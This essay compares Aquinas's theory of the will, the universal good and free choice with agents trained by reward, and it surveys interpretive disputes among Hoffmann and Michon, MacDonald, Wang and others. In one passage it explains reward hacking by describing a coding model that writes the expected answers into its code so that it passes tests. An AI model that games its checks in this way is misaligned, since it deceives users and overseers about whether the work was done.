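# Aquinas on the Will and the Universal Good, Compared with Agents Trained to Maximize Reward

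## Aquinas's will and training by reward

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) was an Italian Dominican friar whose writings became central to Catholic philosophy. Following Aristotle, he held that everything has an inclination toward what suits it. Humans have a special form of this inclination, the will, by which they want things because their intellect understands them as good. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out behavior, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more common. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

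Aquinas's account of the will and training by reward both concern how something comes to act for an end, and writers already borrow terms from one to discuss the other. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, an article on the philosophy of mind and AI design, describes artificial agents that operate "in terms of rewards and values". *EudAImonia* (Rusnak and Seals, 2024) proposes a training recipe for language models that draws on Christian virtue ethics. Whether such borrowing is harmless depends on what a will is and what reward does. The usual contrast, that people will the good while machines maximize a number, is slightly inaccurate about both.

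### Three kinds of appetite

For Aquinas, anything that tends toward what suits it has an "appetite," whether or not it has a mind. In *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, part of his disputed questions *On Truth*, he explains that the Latin verb *appetere* means to strive for something, as if stretching toward it. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he sorts appetites by the knowledge that goes with them: natural appetite in things that know nothing, sensitive (or animal) appetite in things that sense, and rational appetite, which is the will, in things that understand.

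A stone has natural appetite. In the physics Aquinas inherited, it falls because heaviness is part of its nature. The stone therefore has a principle of its own movement inside it, whereas an arrow moves toward a target because an archer shoots it, and gains no tendency to seek targets. Neither knows where it is going, and Aquinas thinks nothing can direct itself to an end it does not know, so both must be directed by someone who does know, the arrow by the archer and the stone by God. In *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, he groups clocks and engines with the arrow, as things whose movements show the order of a reason they do not have.

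A sheep has sensitive appetite, so it runs when it sees a wolf. Because perception moves it, an animal can pursue whatever its senses present, whereas a stone's natural appetite has one fixed object. But Aquinas thinks that an animal that sees something attractive cannot help craving it, and does not grasp what makes it good. *Rational Appetite (Will)*, a study guide from Aquinas Online, quotes his statement in the *Summa theologiae* that the senses apprehend some particular good, such as something sweet, without knowing "the aspect of goodness".

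A person has both a sensitive appetite and a will. Aquinas writes in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947) that through the will people want individual things, but under a general description, as when someone wants a thing "because it is good". He borrows Aristotle's example that people can hate every kind of thief, although no one can perceive thieves in general through the senses. Through the will, people can also want things they cannot perceive with the senses at all, such as knowledge or virtue.

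Aquinas does not always give the same reason for treating the will as a separate power. In the *Summa* he argues that what the intellect grasps differs in kind from what the senses grasp, so the appetites that follow them differ too. In the earlier *The Tendency to Good and the Will* he starts with control. He says that a stone has an inclination, an animal also has within it something that sets the inclination going, and a rational creature has the inclination itself in its power, so that it "can incline or not incline". The difference in knowledge comes second, as something this control requires. This order matters for machines because a system that handled a general concept of goodness would go some way toward meeting the condition in the *Summa*, but might be no nearer to controlling its own inclinations.

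On either account the will depends on the intellect, because the will has no knowledge of its own. Aquinas writes in *The Will*, another question of the *Summa*, that "it is the good as intellectively understood that moves the will." A person has to think of something as good in some respect before wanting it. Philosophers call this thesis the guise of the good. People can still want what is bad. In Aquinas's example of fornication, the person wants a real pleasure, and the badness of the act is no part of what he is after. Judgment can also shift with mood, so that revenge seems fitting to a man when he is angry but not when he is calm.

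The will also acts on the intellect, as when someone decides whether to learn an art. The intellect moves the will by presenting it with a goal, while the will moves the intellect by causing it to act. Aquinas holds that every act of will requires a prior apprehension. If every apprehension also required a prior act of will, there would be an infinite regress, but he holds that some do not.

### Two senses of "universal good"

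Aquinas says that the will's object is the universal good, and he uses the phrase for two different things.

The good in general is the goodness that people see in anything they want. It relates to the will as color relates to sight. Eyes see things as colored rather than looking for a separate thing called color, and a person who wants soup, a promotion, or revenge wants each as good in some way. Aquinas writes in *The manner in which the will is moved* (New Advent's edition) that the good in general includes many particular goods. Each particular good is limited, and a person can always see it as lacking something.

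The perfect good lacks nothing, and whoever had it would have nothing left to want. Aquinas identifies it with happiness, or beatitude, and argues that people can find it only in God. Grisez (2008) sets out the argument in *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings* before attacking it. Happiness must satisfy desire completely, and because the will's object is the universal good, nothing less will satisfy it. Every created thing has only a share of goodness, so only God can satisfy the will.

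Pruss (2010), in *The insatiaty of the will*, worries that this argument uses "universal" in two senses. The will's object is universal in the sense that a person can want *every* good. God is universal in the sense that every other good is good by sharing in him. It does not follow from a person's ability to want every good that anyone wants God. Pruss offers a repair but does not claim that it is what Aquinas meant. A person fully sensitive to value would appreciate every good within reach but could not have them all, because nobody can enjoy infinitely many friends at once and committing to one activity rules out others. Such a person would stop missing the rest only by possessing the source that makes all those goods good. The repair depends on a premise about God that readers outside Aquinas's theology will not grant. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that nothing finite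 satisfies the will, not that anything else does.

Aquinas thinks people choose the means to their last end, but not the last end itself, for whose sake they want everything else. In *The Will*, he argues that the will holds to happiness by nature, much as the intellect holds to the first principles of reasoning. He denies that this is coercion, because coercion goes against an inclination and the will is itself inclined to happiness. In *Man's Ultimate End*, he accounts for disagreement about where happiness lies by distinguishing the concept of a last end from the thing in which a person looks for it. Everyone wants their own fulfillment, but some look for it in riches and others in pleasure, just as everyone likes sweetness but some like wine best and others honey.

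On Aquinas's account, nature, and behind nature God, has already set the last end for people, so they don't differ from machines by choosing their ultimate goals. For him, the difference must lie in how wide that end is and in how a person gets from it to a particular act. Aquinas's argument that no particular good compels the will starts from there.

Aquinas's readers disagree about how broad a person's last end is. The philosopher Scott MacDonald takes the single end each person has at a given time to be "something general and abstract", a life complete in goodness. Grisez replies that Aquinas meant something concrete. In the same article of the *Summa*, Aquinas mentions gluttons whose god is their belly, and he treats people who seek pleasure, repose, natural gifts and virtue together as taking the whole set for one complete good. Neither remark would be relevant if the end were only an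 abstraction, so Grisez's reading seems to fit the text better. The choice affects the comparison with machines, because the last end as MacDonald describes it is too abstract to guide anyone's next action. Grisez's reading gives each person, at any one time, one definite object or set of objects that orders the rest, which looks rather more like an engineer's objective.

### Reward, loss and policy

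A reward is a number that a training procedure gives to a system's behavior and uses to adjust the system. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the researcher Alex Turner, quotes the textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning how to "map situations to actions" so as to maximize that number. This map is called the policy. In current systems, it is implemented by a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) to turn an input into a probability for each possible action.

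Suppose a robot picks up litter half the time it comes across it and otherwise rolls past. The training procedure gives a reward of 1 for picking it up and 0 for rolling past. After each round, the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make whatever the robot did before a reward more probable in similar situations. After many rounds, the robot picks up litter nearly every time. When the reward comes only after a long series of steps, the procedure spreads credit back over the earlier ones. This lets a program learn to pass up a small reward now for a larger total later, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute article compares to delayed gratification. The rewards normally end when training does, and the policy keeps working without them.

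Language models are first trained to lower a loss, which is a number that measures error. The procedure takes a passage of ordinary text, hides the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word), and has the model assign a probability to every candidate. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training makes small corrections to the model to lower the loss, and repeating this over trillions of words produces a system that can continue almost any text.

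Training by reward comes afterward. The model writes answers, and human raters, another model or an automatic check scores them. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method Rusnak and Seals propose belongs to this stage and uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the scoring.

A trained system steers toward its learned goal, which may differ from the reward. Turner gives a simple example in which an agent is rewarded if and only if it reaches a certain goal, which happens to be the only red object around. Training that favors reward then favors reaching the goal and reaching red things equally, so we can't tell from the scores alone which of these the agent has learned.

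Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to track. For example, a programming model can pass every test without solving the problem by writing the expected answers into its code instead of a function that computes them.

### What "it maximizes reward" can mean

People who say that a trained system maximizes reward may be making any of three claims.

They may mean that *training selects for reward*. This is true of reinforcement learning by construction, and it describes the procedure.

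They may mean that *the system's behavior scores high*. This is a measurement, and behavior that scores high in the situations used for training can score low elsewhere. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods reach the best possible policy, but only under conditions such as trying every action. Turner notes that a real machine that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Or they may mean that *the system aims at reward*, which is a claim about its learned goal. Under Turner's test, a "reward optimizer" reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The first two claims don't establish this one. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants but did not produce animals whose overriding aim is to leave them.

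Researchers understandably conflate the claims. De Font Reaulx, in a talk on reward and value, summarizes the field's standard mathematical model as one in which reward "teaches and is the target". Reward is the target in the model of the task, where it determines which policy counts as best, but a network trained on the task may have come to pursue something else.

Turner originally argued that reward would probably not become a trained system's main goal, and later limited that argument to one family of training methods. In a follow-up under the pen name TurnTrout, he writes that language models learn about reward from text before any reward training starts, so they may already have reward-seeking thoughts that this training could strengthen. He now considers reward more likely to become a system's main goal than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce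 this goal spontaneously.

For Aquinas, reward would be an end for an agent, as happiness is for the will, only if the agent aimed at it. A thing directs itself to an end by knowing the end and how the means lead to it. If training merely selects for reward, perhaps only the engineers have this knowledge, as only the archer knows the arrow's target. Comparing "the good" with "reward" therefore means comparing what a will wants with what a training procedure uses, and these need not play the same role in the two kinds of agent.

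That leaves open whether there is a real difference in agency between a being that wants things as good and a system whose training has made some behavior more likely, or only a difference in how much each can take into account. Some accounts of reward learning already allow reasoning to change desires. De Font Reaulx treats rewards as evidence about what is valuable, and describes someone who wants a donut but wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

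Another question is whether people actually will in the way Aquinas describes, or whether the human side of the comparison is an ideal. Grisez gives the example of Miriam, a devout woman who has ordered her life toward God's kingdom. She tells her mother a small lie to keep the peace with her sister, though she believes the lie is a sin. Because the lie cannot serve the kingdom, Grisez concludes that Miriam has two ultimate ends at once, which Aquinas thought impossible.

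## Aquinas's argument that no particular good compels the will

Aquinas would say that Miriam did not have to lie. She wanted to keep the peace with her sister, which was a real good, but he thinks no limited good can force a person to choose it. He argues for this in three questions of the *Summa* and, at greatest length, in the sixth of his disputed questions *On Evil* (*De malo*), which opens with twenty-four arguments for the opposite view.

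Aquinas was writing during a controversy over whether the will acts by necessity. Nascimento (2021), in *Questão disputada sobre o mal*, dates the text to around 1270. In December 1270 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned thirteen theses, one of which was that the human will wills or chooses by necessity. Aquinas calls this view heretical, because nobody earns merit or blame by doing what they could not avoid. He also counts it among the oddest opinions in philosophy. If people will everything by necessity, he says, then deliberation, advice, commands, praise and punishment are pointless, and moral philosophy has nothing to study. Anyone who believes in praise and blame therefore has a reason to look for a mistake in the case for necessity, and to find it Aquinas needs an account of how the will works.

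### Three kinds of necessity

Aquinas defines the necessary as what cannot fail to be. In *The Will*, he distinguishes three sources of necessity. Natural necessity comes from what a thing is, as when a triangle's angles must add up to two right angles. Necessity of the end comes from a goal, as when someone needs food to live or needs a horse to make a journey properly. Necessity of coercion comes from an outside agent who leaves someone unable to do otherwise.

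The will cannot be coerced, because coercion goes against inclination and willing is an inclination. Hoffmann and Michon (2017) conclude in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* that one person can force another to do something but not to will it, just as nobody can make a stone rise by its own inclination.

The will is subject to necessity of the end. Someone who wills to cross the sea must will a ship. But Hoffmann and Michon point out that the traveler still has a choice, because he can give up the crossing.

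The will desires happiness, its last end, by natural necessity. An objector in *The Will* asks how we can then be masters of our acts. Aquinas replies that we are masters of them insofar as we can choose this or that, so our mastery doesn't extend to the desire for the last end.

Aquinas uses "free" in two senses. Hoffmann and Michon explain that an act is free in the broad sense if it comes from the person's own will. Free choice (*liberum arbitrium*) also requires that the person could have avoided the act. People want happiness freely in the broad sense, although they have no choice about it. The argument about particular goods is meant to establish free choice.

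### The argument in steps

Aquinas spreads the argument over several texts. He explains what an object must be like to move the will by necessity in the question on how the will is moved, in New Advent's edition. He discusses what the intellect can consider in New Advent's *Choice, which is an act of the will*, and the means to happiness mainly in *The Will*.

1. A person can will anything that the intellect can grasp as good.
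2. An object moves a power by necessity only if it has, in every respect, the feature that the power responds to. The will responds to goodness.
3. So an object settles what a person wills only if it is good from every point of view. Only the perfect good, happiness, meets this condition.
4. Every particular good lacks some good. The intellect can therefore consider either what is good about it or what it lacks.
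5. The intellect can also see something good in not willing or not acting. So a person can turn down any particular good.
6. A particular good could still bind a person by being the only way to happiness. But people can be happy without most particular goods, and they do not always recognize the indispensable ones as indispensable.
7. Therefore no particular good moves the will by necessity.

(Medieval writers say that the intellect understands and the will chooses. Strictly, as Hoffmann and Michon note, a person does these things by means of the intellect and the will.)

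Aquinas supports step 6 by extending his comparison between happiness and the first principles of reasoning. People cannot help accepting a conclusion once they see that denying it would mean denying a first principle, but they can doubt it until they have followed the proof. Similarly, some goods are necessary for happiness, namely those by which a person holds to God. Nobody in this life sees that connection with certainty, so even God does not yet compel the will, though those who see him in heaven cannot help loving him.

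Some of our freedom therefore depends on ignorance. A person who fully understood the link between God and happiness would have no choice about loving God. But we would still be free to refuse soup or a promotion, however much we knew, because happiness does not depend on either. For the same reason, the blessed in heaven keep some free choice. Hoffmann and Michon suggest that an angel could still decide whom to talk to and about what.

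Aquinas also allows exceptions that are hard to reconcile with his argument. In *The Will* he states that "no particular good moves it by necessity". But in the question on how the will is moved, he writes that people necessarily will to exist and to live, because they cannot reach their last end otherwise, and *On Evil* adds understanding to the list. These are particular goods by his own classification, and people do sometimes give up their lives. He could reply, as in step 6, that people do not always see an indispensable means as indispensable. A martyr, for example, does not regard staying alive as the way to happiness. That reply preserves the argument but weakens the claim that people necessarily will to live.

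### Exercise and specification

Aquinas distinguishes between whether a person wills at all, which he calls the exercise of the act, and what the person wills, which he calls its specification. He explains the distinction by developing his comparison of goodness with color.

Aquinas compares happiness to an object colored all over, and every other good to an object colored only in patches. A person with open eyes has to see the first object when it is held in front of them, though they can still look away, which is a matter of exercise. They can fail to see the second object even while facing it, by looking at a colorless part.

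A person thinking about happiness therefore cannot will its opposite. But nobody has to think about happiness at any given moment, so even happiness does not compel the exercise of the will. In *On Evil*, Aquinas compares this to heat, which warms what it reaches but would not necessarily warm someone who could repel it at will.

A person can therefore avoid willing a particular good in two ways. Someone on a diet who sees a cake in a bakery can think about something else, or he can keep thinking about the cake and consider that it is bad for his health. He can avoid willing happiness only in the first way, by thinking about something else.

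The comparison has a weak point, because colorless patches make a difference only if the person can direct his eyes toward them. If his eyes moved by reflex to the brightest color, he would see the colored part every time, and the patches would give him no freedom. Aquinas therefore has to explain how people direct their attention as well as what they can attend to.

### The architect and the medicine

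In *On Evil*, Aquinas again uses the difference between animals and people to explain why the will can incline to more than one thing. An animal responds in one way to each individual thing it senses, whereas people act on general concepts. An architect with a general concept of a house can be inclined to build a square house, a round one or one of another shape, because the concept covers all of them and is not limited to any one.

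The concept of good is general in the same way. Hoffmann and Michon treat this generality as the foundation of Aquinas's position. On their reading, no particular good contains all there is to goodness, so a person can always switch from the point of view that makes an action look good to another.

The house example shows only that a general goal does not by itself determine what an agent does. Aquinas needs more than this, because something else may determine it. The concept of a house leaves the shape open, but the plot, the budget and the client's taste may together settle it. Similarly, a chess program's goal of winning leaves its first move open, but a calculation then determines the move.

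Aquinas's other example, about medicine, describes how a person goes from willing a general end to willing a particular act. Because someone wills to be healthy, he deliberates about what would make him healthy, concludes that a certain medicine would, and wills to take it. The will has moved itself in the sense that, by willing the end, the person has brought himself to will the means. Aquinas compares this to discovery, in which people use what they already know to find out what they do not. He then argues that the will does not move itself by necessity, because deliberation, unlike a proof, can lead to opposite conclusions.

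The person must also have willed to deliberate. If willing that required an earlier deliberation, which he also had to will, he could never begin. Aquinas concludes that something outside the will must first move it. He identifies this as God, who moves each thing according to its nature and so moves the will without fixing it on one outcome. Hoffmann and Michon observe that Aquinas never explains how a person can will something contingently when God wills that it happen and nothing can frustrate God's will. On his account, people need an outside cause to set them going, so needing one does not distinguish machines from people.

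### The option that looks best

For animals, Aquinas accepts the idea that a chooser takes whatever it ranks highest. An objector in New Advent's text on choice argues that a sheep seems to choose, because it eats one kind of grass and refuses another. Aquinas answers that nature has set the sheep's appetite on the grass it eats, so the sheep goes for it without choosing, as fire goes up rather than down.

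The objector also cites a cleverer animal, a hound that chases a stag to a place where the road splits in three. The hound sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas attributes this cleverness to God's design, and gives as evidence that all animals with the same nature behave alike.

Later in the same question, an objector argues that people are no different. He imagines a hungry man between two portions of food that are equally appetizing and equally far away. The example goes back to Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, which discusses why the earth stays still in the middle of the world. (Later writers put a donkey in the man's place, and philosophers now know the puzzle as Buridan's ass.) The objector reasons in four moves:

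- The man will not move toward either portion, since he has no more reason to go one way than the other.
- If he cannot choose an option that is merely equal to another, he certainly cannot choose one that looks worse.
- So when one option looks best, he must choose it.
- Every choice is of something that looks better in some way, so every choice is necessary.

In modern terms, the objector gives each option a score and claims that a person must choose the highest-scoring one. Aquinas replies in a single sentence that if two things are equal in one respect, nothing prevents us from considering some point on which one is superior, so that the will inclines toward that one.

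This answer to the objection is surprisingly limited. Aquinas discusses only the tie, but the objector's conclusion is about cases where one option already looks better. Aquinas also does not claim that a person can choose what looks worse. He seems to grant that once the man notices a point in favor of one portion, he will choose it. He rejects the assumption that the options can be ranked in only one way.

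His reply extends to unequal options. Suppose a person rates a cake 9 for taste and 2 for health, and an apple 5 for taste and 8 for health. Whichever he takes looks better in the respect he is considering. In *On Evil*, Aquinas makes the same point without numbers when he says that what is good for health may not be good for enjoyment. A person can't apply the rule "choose the best" until something determines which respect counts.

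The objector can reply that people add the respects up. If this person gives health twice the weight of taste, the cake scores 13 and the apple 21, so he must take the apple after all. Aquinas could answer that people don't have fixed weights, that they can change their weights, or that they can always consider a further respect. In the reply he mentions only the last of these. He would need a further respect even when one option is fresher, nearer, larger and cheaper than its rival. In that case he would probably have to appeal to the good of not acting, which a hungry man could in principle consider but which seems unlikely to motivate him.

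In *On Evil*, Aquinas gives three reasons why someone may see an option in one way rather than another. One consideration may outweigh the rest, as when a person follows reason in preferring what is useful for health to what is pleasant. A chance event, in the person's mind or outside it, may draw attention to one circumstance and away from others. The person's disposition, including passions and habits, also matters. But following the weightier consideration is what the objector says people do, and a chance event is not under the person's control. Aquinas's defense therefore depends on a later reply in the same text, where he adds that the will can block what is moving it, because the person can stop considering the attractive feature or start considering what is wrong with the option.

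Hoffmann and Michon develop this into a theory of practical reasoning. Someone in Boston who needs to get to New York quickly concludes that she should fly. If she adds that she wants to save money, she concludes that she should drive, and if she adds that she should spend more time with her family, she concludes that she should stay home. Her original reasoning wasn't wrong and its premises are still true, whereas in a mathematical proof a new premise never undoes a valid conclusion.

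Hoffmann and Michon allow that reasons sometimes necessitate a decision. If a physician's ends are fixed and she only has to decide how best to save a patient's life, she may find that a less invasive treatment would work, and then she has a decisive medical reason not to amputate. But an army physician may also be needed elsewhere, and then she has to weigh her patient against military or political ends. They argue that if she cannot rank these ends against each other, her reasons do not decisively favor either choice, though she acts for a reason whichever she chooses.

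They conclude that the person must have the power to give one set of reasons more weight than another, though they acknowledge that Aquinas never says so explicitly. They also think nothing can fully explain why someone settles on one set. This is a better answer to the objector than Aquinas's own, because it covers options that are not tied. But it works only if some ends cannot be ranked against each other. If a person had one complete scale for everything she cared about, all her choices would be like the decision about amputation.

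### From "lacks something" to "can be refused"

Aquinas argues that because people can see any particular good as lacking something, they can refuse it. But "can" may have a different meaning in each claim. A good swimmer whose hands are tied can swim in the sense that she knows how, but she cannot swim now. A man may likewise be able to understand the drawbacks of a job offer and yet not think of them on the day he accepts it. If nothing under his control would have brought them to mind, his general ability to understand them does not show that he could have refused the offer.

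Hoffmann and Michon concede that Aquinas's direct reply does not rule out that the intellect determined the deliberation leading to a particular choice. Readers since the thirteenth century have disagreed about whether he can avoid that result.

Seeing a lack is also different from having a reason to refuse. A patient may notice that a medicine tastes foul and take it without hesitation. Aquinas thinks that people can will something only if it seems good in some respect, so the patient can refuse the medicine only if refusing seems good in some way. Step 5 allows that not acting can seem good. But then the patient has two goods to compare, and the objector can say that the patient must choose whichever seems better. A computer program could list the drawbacks of every option and take the option with the highest total score. It would represent each option as lacking something, but it still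 could not have done otherwise.

Aquinas does argue persuasively for a narrower claim, that the goodness of a limited thing is not enough by itself to determine that a person will choose it. In the question on how the will is moved, in New Advent's edition, he asks separately whether the will's object, the passions and God move it by necessity. His argument that particular goods lack something belongs to the part on the object. The argument establishes free choice only if people also control what they consider. His case for free choice therefore depends more on his claims about the will's exercise than on his claims about the limits of particular goods, although he usually stresses the limits.

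### From the good in general to one perfect good

The other doubtful inference is from the good in general to a single perfect good. Aquinas makes it in *Of Those Things in Which Man's Happiness Consists*, where he reasons that because the will's object is the universal good, only the universal good can satisfy the will.

Pruss objected that "universal" changes meaning during the argument. Aquinas's own comparison with sight shows the same problem. The object of sight is color in general, but it does not follow that there is one perfectly colored thing, or that people are looking for it. Similarly, if every reader reads a book, it does not follow that they all read the same one. So even if people want each thing as good, there need not be one good that they want in everything.

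Aquinas has other arguments for a single last end. One, in *Of Man's Last End*, is that if people wanted each thing only for the sake of something further, without limit, they would never start wanting anything. This is a good argument that each chain of purposes has to stop somewhere, but it does not show that all the chains stop in the same place. A woman might study because she wants to know things and cook because she loves her children, with no further purpose behind either.

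He also argues that the last end must satisfy a person completely, and that two things cannot both do this, because a person who had one would still want the other. This rules out two complete goods, but a person could still pursue several incomplete ones without ever looking for a complete one. Aquinas adds that everything people can want belongs to one class, and that every class has a first principle. A reader who doubts that some classes, such as colored things, have a first principle will also doubt this general claim.

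Aquinas thinks people can pursue happiness without always having it in mind. Even jokes serve this last end, he says, because they give the joker pleasure or relaxation, and a traveler does not have to think about the destination at every step. This makes his view a more believable description of everyday life but also harder to test, because a person who never thinks about any overall end would not be evidence against it.

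Aquinas makes a more modest version of the claim in *Whether every man desires happiness?*, an article of the *Summa* in CCEL, an online library of Christian classics. He writes that wanting happiness in general is just wanting one's will to be satisfied, which everyone wants, wherever they look for happiness. The end that everyone necessarily wants is therefore very abstract, and a reader could accept the claim without believing in God.

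Aquinas accepts the saying that a happy person has everything he desires, but only if it refers to what people desire by nature. Some of the things people come to want through their own reasoning make them unhappy, because having those things gets in the way of what they desire by nature.

The argument about particular goods does not depend on this inference. It assumes that every particular good is limited, but not that an unlimited good exists. An atheist could accept that no limited good compels the will and conclude that nothing does. But the atheist would lose Aquinas's explanation of why deliberation has a fixed starting point.

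### The end that people cannot give up

Aquinas argues for free choice and for a fixed end in the same article. Just before he concludes that people choose freely, he writes that they cannot will to be unhappy. Since people have a fixed end on his account, a fixed goal would not distinguish a machine from a person. A system trained by reward may or may not learn such a goal.

If there is a difference, it lies in what people can question beneath that end. In New Advent's text on choice, Aquinas gives the example of a physician. A physician, as a physician, starts from the aim of health and chooses only the treatments. But the health of the body serves the good of the soul, so someone looking after the soul can treat health as one possible means and may even prefer sickness. Aquinas quotes Paul's statement that he is powerful when he is weak.

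A medical program that ranks treatments by how long patients survive resembles the physician at work. To resemble the person looking after the soul, it would have to be able to treat survival as one good among others and sometimes give it up for a wider good. Aquinas thinks that only an immaterial power can have an object as wide as the good in general, but that claim needs a separate defense. A person can ask what health is for, and then what the good of the soul is for, but even she must stop at happiness, because there is nothing further for which she could give it up.

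## Philosophical disputes over the argument

Henry of Ghent, a theologian who taught in Paris in the decades after Aquinas died, thought Aquinas's account left people no real choice. On Henry's reading, a person wills whatever her intellect finally judges best, and she has no control over what her intellect judges. Philosophers still disagree about whether Aquinas held this view. If he did, then on his account the will works much like a program's rule for selecting its highest-rated option.

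Other critics have attacked Aquinas's claims that each person has one last end and that people want things only as good.

### Does the final judgment settle the choice?

Suppose that Anna has a job offer. She thinks about it for a week and concludes that, all things considered, she should accept. Hoffmann and Michon set out an argument that would make her choice unavoidable. Applied to Anna, it runs as follows:

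1. Anna can't change the fact that if she finally judges that she should accept, she will choose to accept.
2. By the time she chooses, her judgment is in the past, and she can't change that either.
3. So she can't avoid choosing to accept.

The argument relies on the principle that whatever follows necessarily from something necessary is itself necessary. Hoffmann and Michon point out that when opponents use this principle to argue that God's foreknowledge leaves people no choice, Aquinas disputes their premises and doesn't challenge the principle. Premise 2 is hard to deny, but it shows only that Anna can't undo her judgment afterward. If she could have judged differently during the week, the choice was still hers. Much of the dispute is therefore about what produced her judgment.

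Aquinas's remarks about premise 1 seem to conflict. In *On Truth* he writes that however strongly reason prefers one option, "the will does not follow reason of necessity." Two questions later he writes that a person's judgment about what to do now can never be contrary to what she wants. Hoffmann and Michon reconcile the passages by suggesting that a judgment becomes final only when the person's will adheres to it. If so, premise 1 is true but harmless, because Anna's will has already helped make the judgment final.

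Intellectualists reject this solution and hold that acts of the intellect fully account for every act of the will. Bowlin (1998), in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas*, explains why this reading is appealing. We understand why someone acted when we learn what she saw as good about the action. If her will could move without such a judgment, its movements would be random. Bowlin gives the example of a traveler who intends to cross the sea and finds three equally seaworthy ships. She can pick any of them arbitrarily. But if she decides that one ship is best, that judgment, together with her intention to cross safely, makes her choice of it necessary.

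On this reading, a person has modest power over the exercise of her will. Because she wants to cross, she starts looking for a way, but her intellect determines which way she takes. She can't control the result by deciding what to believe, either, because she can choose to look at the evidence about the ships but can't choose whether it convinces her.

In 1277 Bishop Tempier condemned a longer list of theses than he had in 1270, including the thesis that the will cannot abstain from what reason prescribes. Bowlin thinks the condemned articles included Aquinas's own view that the intellect determines what the will does. But he accepts this intellectualist reading of Aquinas only for ordinary human action. He argues that Aquinas used Augustine's idea of a will that can move on its own to explain how Adam could sin in Eden. Aquinas believed that Adam had no ignorance or unruly passion to mislead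 him, so a mistaken judgment would not easily explain the sin. Bowlin concludes that Aquinas used different accounts of the will for different parts of the biblical story and never tried to combine them.

If the intellectualists are right about ordinary action, evaluations lead to actions in the same way in people and machines, though the two may still differ in what they can evaluate and whether they understand it as good. Bowlin's traveler takes the ship she judges best, just as a route-planning program takes the route it ranks best, and neither could have done otherwise given its evaluation.

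Robert Pasnau also reads Aquinas as a determinist, but he gives the will a larger role. According to Hoffmann and Michon, Pasnau thinks a person can reject a judgment that conflicts with her long-term goals and other higher-level desires. Anna might judge the job good but turn it down because she has always wanted to work for herself. But those higher-level desires, together with everything else about the world at that moment, make her choice inevitable. On Pasnau's reading, people differ from animals because they can subject their impulses to higher-level desires, not because their future is more open.

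Hoffmann and Michon reply that Aquinas does describe this kind of freedom, but attributes it to animals. Aquinas says that a dog can bark or keep quiet but has to bark when something excites it, whereas people can accept or refuse the impulses of their passions. If he had thought that people's higher-level desires fixed their choices just as firmly, we would expect him to say so here. This is an argument from silence, but the contrast would be odd if Pasnau were right. A program could have the structure Pasnau describes. Its long-term goals could overrule the option it first rated best, but its goals, ratings and input would together still determine what it did.

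### Judging one's own judgments

Scott MacDonald reads Aquinas as a libertarian, meaning someone who thinks that people have free choice and that free choice is incompatible with determinism. MacDonald starts from Aquinas's remark that people can judge their own judgments. For example, after concluding that she should take the job, Anna can ask whether that conclusion was sound, and perhaps realize that she was mainly trying to get away from her current boss. D'Attore (2012), in *Thomas Aquinas on the role of second-order judgment in human electio*, summarizes MacDonald as claiming that these second-order judgments give people alternatives that do not depend on a change in their circumstances.

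But something must produce Anna's judgment about her judgment. If the evidence determines it, she has no more control than before, and if a third judgment determines it, the same problem arises for that one. Hoffmann and Michon note that MacDonald mentions this difficulty without solving it. D'Attore objects instead that MacDonald leaves too little for the will to do. If freedom lay entirely in judgment, every wrong choice would come from a mistake of the intellect, which Aquinas consistently avoids saying. D'Attore thinks MacDonald is trying to explain a mechanism that Aquinas deliberately left undescribed.

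MacDonald's reading would distinguish people from a program that rates its options once and acts, but less clearly from one that checks its first answer with a second procedure, as many do. The difference would have to be that a person's review could have turned out another way in exactly the same circumstances, and MacDonald does not explain how.

### Several conclusions at once

Wang (2008), in *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will*, denies that a person facing a real choice has a single final judgment to reach. He imagines a woman who wants a salary and could become either a teacher or a car mechanic. Both jobs would pay her, and each has benefits the other lacks, so she can correctly reason to either one. She can conclude that teaching is the right answer only if she first makes its particular benefits part of her goal, which her original goal does not require.

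Wang finds support in Aquinas's distinction between consent and choice. Aquinas writes in the *Summa* that a person who finds several suitable means through deliberation consents to each of them before preferring one. On Wang's reading, people form this preference by choosing, not by reasoning further. This would undermine premise 1 in Anna's case, because her final judgment would not exist before her choice.

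He borrows another example from the philosopher John Finnis, in which a scholar devoted to the pursuit of truth gives it up to care for his sick wife. The scholar changes how much caring for her matters in his life and then finds the reasons for it more persuasive, even though caring for her is no more reasonable than before.

Wang allows that people sometimes find one option clearly best and take it without having to choose. But he thinks Aquinas makes a "huge claim" that people can see any concrete good as desirable in one way and undesirable in another. He even reads *On Truth* as allowing someone to take an option that reason has ranked lower, as long as it is still reasonable. This reading goes well beyond Aquinas's reply about the hungry man.

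The obvious objection is that Wang's account makes choice a matter of luck. If someone eats Italian food when Mexican food would have been equally good, the goodness of Italian food explains why she ate it. Wang accepts that no further reason explains why she chose it over Mexican food. He calls the choice "a kind of unanalysable fact" and thinks it is still rational, because she had a good reason for what she did.

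It is a good answer to the charge that her choice was senseless, but it does not show that she controlled which of two sensible things she did. A chatbot's model, for example, assigns probabilities to several possible next words, all of which may be reasonable, and the program usually picks one using a random number. The probabilities do not explain why that word came out instead of another likely one, and nobody would conclude that the chatbot had chosen freely. Wang therefore needs the person herself to do the selecting. He says that she does, but he treats this as a basic fact about her that nothing else explains.

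### Responsibility without alternatives

Andrews argues in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo* that Aquinas held a less common form of compatibilism in *On Evil*. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. Most compatibilists are also determinists, but the view Andrews attributes to Aquinas is that people usually have real alternatives and would still be responsible without them.

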